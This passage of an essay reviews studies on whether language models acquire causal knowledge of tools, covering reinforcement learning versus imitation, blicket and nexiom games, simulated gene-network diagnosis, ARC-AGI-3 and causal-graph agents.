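In reinforcement learning, the model completes whole sessions itself. If the model in the restart example were rewarded for every fault it fixed, it would receive a reward after 55% of restarts and 70% of calls to the technician. Training would make it more likely to call the technician, even if it started with the log's 83% figure. But it would not necessarily learn the 55% figure, because the right choice depends only on which action brings more reward.

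*Agent Learning via Early Experience* also compares reinforcement learning with and without earlier training on demonstrations. The WebShop success rates were as follows.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None on this task | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.9% | 64.8% | 0.8% |
| Imitation only | 41.8% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 82.0% | 84.4% | 80.5% |
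| Implicit world modeling, then reinforcement learning | 92.2% | 91.4% | 91.4% |

Reinforcement learning alone nearly failed for both Llama models, but it added about 30 to 40 points when it followed imitation. On ALFWorld, where the untrained models already succeeded in 9% to 25% of tasks, reinforcement learning alone raised the success rates of all three models to between 78% and 84%, about the same as imitation.

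A likely reason is that this kind of training compares several attempts at the same task. If none of them earns a reward, there is nothing to reinforce. With groups of eight attempts, 90% of groups contain a success when the success rate is 25%, but only 6% do when it is 0.8%. Demonstrations can get a model to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning can then make the successful behavior more frequent.

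Zhai and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200 questions, with a search tool that looked through ten paragraphs per question. One copy imitated recorded sessions, and another got a reward for each correct answer. The researchers then gave each copy 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions that required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

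The model trained with reinforcement learning answered 81 of these questions correctly at least once, compared with 77 for the untrained model and 73 for the model trained by imitation. But on a single attempt, the untrained model was right slightly more often than the one trained with reinforcement learning, at 36.3% against 33.5%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new abilities and that imitation took some away.

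The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is weak. The model trained with it solved five questions that the untrained model missed, and missed one that the untrained model solved. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven 22% of the time. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly would also fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time, so failing them doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. The advantage over imitation is better supported. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained by imitation missed, and missed only one that the other solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

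Imitation may have done badly partly because Zhai and colleagues constructed the demonstrations from annotations that identified the paragraphs with the relevant facts. The simulated expert may therefore have known where to look, while the model imitating it had to find out. Imitation also reduced the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, which left the model fewer chances to succeed in 64 attempts.

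### Gopnik's case for active exploration

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors doubt that passive training can produce causal understanding. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), they argue that language models detect patterns in text written by people who have causal models. In their view, a language model might associate the words "fire" and "smoke" without understanding that fire causes smoke. Children, by contrast, build new causal models by trying things out.

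In one study, researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to move it this way, and later work found that they alternated between kicking and lying still, as if comparing the two. In another study, babies smiled when their actions controlled the movement but not when it happened independently, so they seemed to find control rewarding in itself.

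Yiu and colleagues connect this to *empowerment*, a measure of how much information an agent's actions carry about their outcomes. A light switch with two equally used positions has an empowerment of 1 bit. A dial that reliably sets eight brightness levels has 3 bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. If the dial sets a random level each time, it has 0 bits, however varied the results are. An agent that seeks empowerment will prefer the reliable dial, while one that seeks novelty may get stuck watching television static.

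Reinforcement learning on tools does not fully meet Gopnik's standard. Yiu and colleagues follow Woodward in treating reinforcement learning as a narrow form of causal learning, limited to an agent's own actions and the rewards that follow. Exploring can also reduce the agent's rewards in the short run. Zhai and colleagues tried adding a small bonus for finding new combinations of paragraphs, which rewarded novelty rather than control. The model trained with this bonus answered four questions that the untrained model had missed, but missed three that the untrained model had answered. The bonus did not seem to help, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

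Evidence from children shows that actions are important for causal learning, but they need not be the child's own. In one experiment, two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car against a block, which turned on a light. They then did the same themselves, but not if the car had moved by itself. In an experiment by Yiu and colleagues, 80 children and 120 adults watched a narrator put stars into machines that changed their size, then chose a slot to make an extra small star. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, but 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose correctly. These participants had learned from someone else's interventions, which passive training data can also contain.

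Gopnik could reply that children can learn by watching only because they have acted before. Yiu and colleagues say something similar about four-year-olds, who can work out how to intervene from correlations alone. But not all learners need to have acted before, because Lampinen and colleagues trained agents passively and those agents could experiment successfully in new systems.

### Acquiring an ability or bringing it out

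The opposing view is that interactive training mainly brings out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. Zhai and colleagues cite 2025 research by Yue and colleagues, in which models without reinforcement learning caught up with models trained by it on mathematical problems when both had enough attempts. Zhai and colleagues similarly think that reinforcement learning made the model more likely to use existing strategies that tend to lead to correct answers.

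Zhai and colleagues also took successful sessions from after reinforcement learning and measured how probable their text was under the untrained model. The search queries were more probable than the reasoning about the results. This suggests that the training mostly changed how the model used search results, rather than its knowledge of searching. But when the researchers combined one model's searches with the other's reasoning, the differences were too small to confirm this.

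Over long chains of calls, it becomes hard to distinguish acquiring an ability from bringing out an existing one. Suppose a task requires 50 particular calls, and an untrained model makes each with a probability of 0.5. It would complete the chain about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.99, the model succeeds 61% of the time. The untrained model could already make every call in the chain, but it could not do the task in any practical sense.

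Interactive training adds causal knowledge if it gives the model new information about a tool's effects. Researchers could test this by inventing a tool with 20 settings, assigning their effects at random, and asking the model to predict each effect before and after training. If its predictions go from chance to accurate, it has acquired causal knowledge. If it gets better at using familiar tools but still can't predict the new tool's effects, the training has probably brought out existing knowledge.

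Testing Gopnik's view requires training two copies of a model. One would choose its own experiments with the invented tool and train on the results, while the other would train on a complete record of those experiments. If both learned the tool's effects equally well, that would suggest that models benefit from the information rather than from acting to get it. If the copy that only read the record did worse, this would support Gopnik, because both copies had the same results to learn from. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* leaves the question open because it does not compare models that learned from their own trials with models that learned from another model's trials.

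## What tests of language models show

A language model may succeed with a tool because it recalls what people did in similar cases, follows the tool's description, tries actions until one works, or has learned what causes what. A test can distinguish these explanations only if they lead to different results. For example, using invented objects makes recall less useful, and limiting the number of attempts makes trial and error less useful. Most tests use commercial models, so they rarely show which kind of training produced an ability.

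### Which objects switch on the machine?

Early language models did badly on tasks with the blicket detector, a device that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that LaMDA, a Google model, was largely unable to follow the evidence in these tasks. The paper suggests that language alone may not be enough to discover new causal structures, and that learners may have to explore for themselves.

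GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, tested models in a text game where certain objects, called blickets, could switch on a machine. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. Under the OR rule, either blicket switched on the machine by itself, while the AND rule required both at once. The model could put objects on the machine or take them off for up to 32 steps, and then had to say whether each object was a blicket. Random guessing would get every answer right in one of 16 games with four objects and one of 256 with eight.

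The models did better under the OR rule, the more common and intuitive of the two, as would be expected if they relied on recall. They also did worse with eight objects than with four. With eight objects, a player starts with 512 possible explanations, one for each set of blickets under each rule. GPT-4o's tests left an average of one or two of these under the OR rule and about 40 under the AND rule, where random moves left 64. A program that calculated the most informative move at each step always found the right explanation under both rules.

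Whether the AND rule is harder than the OR rule depends on which objects are tested together. With four objects, testing each one alone identifies both blickets under the OR rule. Under the AND rule, the machine stays off in all four tests, and any combination of two or more objects could still be the right one, which leaves 11 possibilities. Testing each group of three objects instead identifies the pair under the AND rule but leaves 11 possibilities under the OR rule. A model that habitually tests single objects will therefore have difficulty with the AND rule.

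Poor exploration explained only part of the models' errors. GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models a record of the ideal program's tests. All of them then did better under the AND rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. In one game where GPT-4o chose its own tests, it incorrectly wrote that one object alone had switched on the machine, and so failed to identify the other blicket.

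The researchers suspect that models picked up a preference for OR rules from human text, because the models' answers to ambiguous cases resembled those of adults rather than those of four-year-olds. This resemblance may not extend to other causal judgments. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on 11 tasks about an effect with two possible causes. For example, if a burglar alarm goes off and a strong wind could have triggered it, learning that the wind was strong makes a burglar less likely. People tend to adjust too little for such news, but most of the models did not make this error.

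The preference for OR rules could be overcome. GX-Chen and colleagues had a model list many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the model did as well under the AND rule as under the OR rule. The procedure did not change the model's parameters, so the model could already reason about AND rules but did not consider them often enough on its own.

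*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar game played by newer models and by people. Two of the four objects were "nexioms", a new name meant to make knowledge of earlier blicket studies less useful. To succeed, a player had to name both the right objects and the right rule. A random answer would be correct about 3% of the time.

| Player | Success under the AND rule | Success under the OR rule |
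| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the best people under the AND rule. But they selected those people for their perfect accuracy, and GPT-5 did better than the average adult. GPT-5 was somewhat less efficient than the best people, using 10.4 tests per successful AND game compared with their 8.5.

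GPT-5 could not have recalled which objects were nexioms, so it must have learned this from its tests. It could have recalled how to test them, because the experiment has a well-known structure even though the name is new. This would be the kind of transfer that Lampinen and colleagues found in Chinchilla. The result counts against the suggestion that language models cannot learn such causal structures, but it leaves open whether they need interactive training first, because GPT-5's training was not purely passive.

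### Repairs without a diagnosis

In the blicket game, success means finding out how the machine works. With real tools, a model can often get the desired result without finding out. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, measured the two separately. They simulated organisms with 20 genes, three external signals and three visible traits. Each organism had one hidden fault, which was either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that was always on. A session went as follows:

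1. The agent ran up to 31 experiments. In each, it could raise, lower or block genes or activate signals, and then saw the traits.
2. It predicted the traits for combinations of changes that it had not tried.
3. It named the fault.
4. It proposed a change to bring the traits back to normal.

The agent had to name the fault before trying a repair, so a successful repair could not influence the diagnosis. The table gives average scores for 20 organisms of medium difficulty.

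| Agent | Repair | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 70% | 10% |

The models could not have reached these scores by recalling biology, because the genes had names such as G008 and the networks were new. In a separate experiment with 320 sessions, real gene names made no difference.

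Trial and error can explain many of the repairs. Every organism had at least one remedy that involved a single gene or signal, and the two Claude models tested every gene in every session. An agent that sees the traits return to normal in an experiment can repeat that change. The simple program's 70% confirms that repair required little understanding. A remedy also doesn't have to remove the fault. If a stuck gene overstimulates a second gene, lowering the second gene can restore the traits while the first stays stuck, just as a restart can bring back a web shop without fixing whatever keeps filling the server's memory.

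Diagnosis is better evidence of causal knowledge. There were 43 possible faults, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Opus 4.6 diagnosed 55% of the organisms, though with only 20 of them that figure is uncertain by about 24 points in either direction. It also diagnosed 53% of a larger set of 60, under a slightly stricter scoring rule. The model could evidently work out many causes in systems it had never encountered.

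An agent could predict the results of actions well and still fail to diagnose faults. Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted 92% of the traits in combinations it had not tried, but diagnosed only 35% of the faults. A program that knew the general formula for gene activity, but not the connections, predicted 93% of the traits and diagnosed 10% of the faults. These agents had a good action-effect model but lacked the part of the causal graph that contained the fault.

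Most of the failures occurred even though enough evidence was available. The available experiments could have identified the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms. Where several faults fitted the initial symptoms but an experiment could distinguish between them, the agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but diagnosed only 30% of these cases correctly. One agent tested gene G008 in three ways, and each result contradicted the theory that G008 was at fault. After another 14 experiments, it named G008 anyway, and its repair worked.

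To find the weak step, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same written records of 43 investigations, with different amounts of help.

| Help given with the record | Accuracy of the seven models |
| --- | --- |
| Two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible faults only | 51–74% |
| None | 37–77% |

Random guessing would pick the right one of two faults half the time, so some models gained almost nothing from the records when they had to derive the predictions themselves. They could compare a prediction with a result, but had difficulty working out what an experiment would show if a particular gene were stuck, which is the kind of prediction a causal model is meant to provide. The three conditions do not form a consistent scale of difficulty, however, because the best score without any help was higher than the best score with two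 possible faults.

Models also treated noise as evidence. When two possible faults would produce almost the same result, the correct answer was that the experiment could not distinguish them. The models gave this answer in only 30–53% of cases and otherwise usually chose the fault whose predicted result was numerically closer to the observed one. A model that does this when using tools could conclude from one slightly faster response that a change of settings had helped.

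Agents that had both raised and lowered the faulty component diagnosed it in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for agents that had changed it in only one direction. Comparing the two effects may make the fault easier to identify. But an agent that already suspects the right component is also more likely to test it in both directions, so the figures do not show that instructing agents to do so would help.

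The agents chose experiments that could separate the true fault from a rival in 24.1% of cases, compared with 19.2% for random choice. Gogleva and colleagues relate this to confirmation bias, a preference for tests that one's favored theory is likely to pass. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this bias in a blicket game. A model alternates between guesses and tests, and the measure is how often it tests combinations that should fail if its guess is right.

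*CausalGame* (2026) tests whether agents are misled by hidden confounders and selective evidence. In one game, the agent sees only the drones that survived. If 20 of 100 drones with engine damage return, and 90 of 100 with wing damage do, wing damage is 4.5 times as common among the survivors, even though engine damage is far more dangerous. People have often told this story about bombers in the Second World War, so recalling it could have helped the agents. The paper still found no agent that showed reliable causal thinking, and it warns that an agent can get a high rating by luck.

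### Running experiments or reading about them

The nexiom study, which Gopnik co-authored, gives some support to her view that learners need to act for themselves. Under the AND rule, 69% of the adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects. Other adults watched a recording of one of these people's tests, and 45% succeeded, although they saw the same evidence. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and 12% succeeded.

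In all the trials that Samiei and colleagues describe, the models chose their own tests, so the trials do not establish the group's claim that language models do not consistently gain from doing so. The 43 simulated organisms mentioned above provide better evidence. The seven models diagnosed between 9% and 58% of the faults from their own experiments, and between 37% and 77% from the shared records. Opus 4.6 had run the experiments in 42 of the 43 records, so the weaker models learned more from reading about a stronger model's experiments than from running their own.

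This need not contradict the human result, because the adults who watched saw tests only as good as those of the people who acted, while the weaker models read about better experiments than they would have run. Good evidence from someone else's actions can evidently help a language model more than poor evidence from its own.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games from the ARC Prize Foundation that come without instructions, so a player has to act to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the games test exploration, modeling, goal-setting and planning. ARC Prize uses "modeling" to mean turning observations into something that can predict future states, which amounts to an action-effect model.

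*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading system scored below 1% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which repaired every simulated organism in the medium set, scored highest, with 0.50% after rescoring in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026.

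Astra is unlikely to have earned its score by recalling particular games, because ARC Prize used a set that it does not publish in full. Long trial and error is also an unlikely explanation, since the score compares the number of actions with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. But the model could have learned how such games tend to work by practicing on similar ones, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether it did.

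The score also depends on what the software around the model preserves. The Standard harness, ARC Prize's usual test software, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with software that also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model's weights were the same in both cases. OpenAI found a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

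A player that forgets why it pressed a button, or what it concluded from the result, has to repeat the test, and each repeat lowers its score. Part of the difference between the two scores therefore reflects memory rather than skill at working out causes. The scores below 1% may understate the older models' abilities for the same reason, although those scores would still be below 2% if tripled.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model can explain a game, since the agents in the organism experiment often succeeded without a correct explanation. One could test whether it can by changing a single rule after several levels, telling the player what has changed, and measuring whether its next action is appropriate. The games also do not test whether a model can avoid being misled by records. The player starts without a log of other people's moves, so it never has to distinguish a figure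 like the 83% from one like the 55%.

Playing the games can involve tool use in the ordinary sense. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for open-source entries to The Duck, a system in which a small open model writes and runs Python code. The code stores the game's state in variables, and the model repeatedly runs code, takes an action and examines the result.

### A saucepan for a hammer

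Some tests require the model to choose a familiar object for an unfamiliar use. In 2023, Eunice Yiu and colleagues asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a stove, a teapot with a round bottom, and a ruler, which people associate with compasses. According to *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025), adults chose the suitable object in 95.7% of such problems, children in 85.2%, GPT-4 in 75.9% and GPT-3.5 in 58.9%.

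A model that relied only on association would choose the ruler and always be wrong, while one that guessed would be right a third of the time. Yiu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that learning from text may not be enough to invent new uses for tools. Gjerde and colleagues object that GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults, yet nobody concluded that children struggle with such problems.

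One study tested models on 20 new problems, written to prevent them from relying on memorised answers. Each problem asked for a substitute for a missing tool and offered four objects, of which two were associated with the tool, one was suitable and one was irrelevant. For example, someone without a hammer could use a saucepan, which is heavy, hard and flat, but not a screwdriver. The 100 human participants were right about 86% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o scored between 72% and 74% when it answered immediately, and 85% when the prompt told it to assess each object before choosing. GPT-3.5 averaged about 39%.

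In a second experiment, adding five objects made the task harder for both people and models, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored well above chance. Replacing the words with pictures made little difference to people or GPT-4o but lowered Claude's accuracy.

This is good evidence that training on records can supply knowledge of why a tool works. GPT-4o has never held a saucepan, and practice with software could not teach it whether one can drive in a nail. Its answers suggest that it connects the task with the properties that matter. It also did better when it assessed each object, which means that it had relevant knowledge it did not always use when it answered at once.

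The models may have recalled some of the answers. Even when a question is new, its solution may appear in the training text, and people have probably written about hitting nails with pans. Simple word associations are not enough to produce such answers, though. Gjerde and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which a program based on word statistics could not identify drying one's feet with a shirt as more sensible than drying them with glasses. GPT-3 later could, to some extent. Choosing an object is also easier than using it, because the model does not have to grip the saucepan, see the nail bend and correct its aim.

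### Tools that affect one another

In a company's software, a call to one tool can change what another tool does. For example, changing a payment may stop a shipment. Song and Cai (2027) argue in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that a system that learns only which events follow one another will make mistakes about such effects, however well it predicts the records.

Their theorem applies if a hidden factor influences both the choice of an action and its result, as severity does in the restart example. The best possible predictor of the records then has an extra error when an agent acts. Its average squared error is at least the average squared difference between its answer and the correct one. For a blind restart, the probability estimated from the log is 0.83 and the correct probability is 0.55, so the extra error is 0.28² ≈ 0.078. This adds to the error of 0.248 that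 even a perfect predictor would have because the outcome is uncertain. In linear systems, doubling the hidden factor's effect on the result quadruples the extra error.

The theorem does not cover a language model that was also trained on reports of interventions or has the hidden factor in its context. In Song and Cai's simulations, a correct causal model had less of an advantage when the recorded actions revealed more about the hidden factor. They also expected errors to grow as effects passed through more components. The extra error rose from 3.39 with one step to 4.24 with eight, but it fluctuated in between, so this is weak evidence for their prediction.

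Their remedy, Causal Compose, adds a causal graph to an agent as follows:

1. Each component of the software records the actions taken on it and the changes that follow.
2. The system links two components if a change in one repeatedly follows an action on the other, in a consistent direction and after a consistent delay.
3. It combines these links into a graph and uses the graph to predict the consequences of a tool call.
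4. It can then check a call that the language model proposes, have the model revise the call if a prerequisite is missing, and compare the actual result with the prediction.

Song and Cai prove that this method will find every real link if it has enough opportunities to test them and can detect the responses. Their proof does not limit how many false links it will also find. For example, if a nightly program updates payments and then shipments, the change in shipments will regularly follow the change in payments without being caused by it. This mistake is less likely with records of the agent's own calls than with records of everything that happened in the system.

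The researchers tested the method on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) and on customer service for a shop and an airline (τ-bench). The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed.

| Task | No added predictions | Predictions from recorded sequences | Correct causal graph | Causal Compose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household | 41.8% | 37.3% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Shop | 38.1% | 33.3% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
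| Airline | 18.2% | 33.3% | 23.8% | 39.1% |

Song and Cai mainly compare their method with predictions from recorded sequences, which gives gains of 12.2, 21.5 and 5.7 points. But those predictions worsened results in the household and shop tasks. Compared with an agent without such help, the gains are 7.8, 16.8 and 20.9 points. Gains elsewhere were small in absolute terms. On API-Bank, a test of programming interfaces, a graph the system had discovered raised the success rate from 3.6% to 4.6%, and the correct graph raised it to 5.7%.

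Factors other than causal information also contributed to the improvement. In the household tasks, an agent with the correct graph completed just one more of the 134 tasks than an agent without a graph. In another comparison on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate from 45% to 75% with the same correct graph. Causal Compose also checks prerequisites and results, which could help an agent even without new causal information.

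The samples may also have been small. Shop scores such as 38.1% and 52.4% match 8 and 11 successes in 21 tasks. Song and Cai advise readers to treat results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

If these differences are real, they are still evidence about the language model's knowledge. The correct graph added 14 points in the shop, so the model had either lacked that information or failed to use it. The graph added almost nothing in the household tasks, perhaps because the model already had the relevant knowledge, such as that one has to open a fridge before taking something out. The model could plausibly recall that kind of fact, but it is less likely to recall the rules of one company's software, which it has to read in the tools' descriptions or discover by making calls.

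### Faulty tools and side effects

A model's response to a failed call can also help to separate the explanations. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose inserting several kinds of error into a tool's output, such as a message that the call is badly formatted, a message that the tool cannot do the job, or a result that makes no sense. The tester checks whether the agent responds differently to each and revises its plan. In their view, an agent that repeats the failed call behaves as if it had no model of the consequences, while one that identifies the kind of error and changes its strategy behaves as if it had one.

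They have not yet run this test, and a model could pass it without causal knowledge. Error messages often describe the problem, so a model may only need to read the message to change strategy. It could also have learned set responses, such as waiting after a timeout or looking up the correct name after an unknown-tool message, from records of programmers at work.

Failing the test would not prove a lack of causal knowledge either. A model that makes up an answer after a tool call visibly fails, as in Sethi and Kenzhebayev's experiment, may still have learned what the tool does.

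A fault that produces no error message would be more revealing. Suppose a tester changes `restart_server` so that it reports success without restarting anything. A model that relies on the report will tell the user that the server has restarted, but one that predicts that a restart will reset the server's uptime can check the uptime and detect the fault. Because restarts are familiar, a model might recall this check rather than infer it, so the tester should also use an invented tool whose description explains how it works but does not say how to check that it worked.

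Side effects allow a similar test. A tester could write in one description that refunds cancel the payment record, and in another that the warehouse ships only orders with a payment record. Before the model makes any calls, the tester asks what will happen to an unshipped order if the customer gets a partial refund. Neither description contains the answer, so the model has to combine the two causal links to predict that the order will not ship. The tester can then change the first description so that refunds leave the payment record in place, and see whether the prediction changes. A model that answers from its general knowledge of online shops would probably give the same answer both times.
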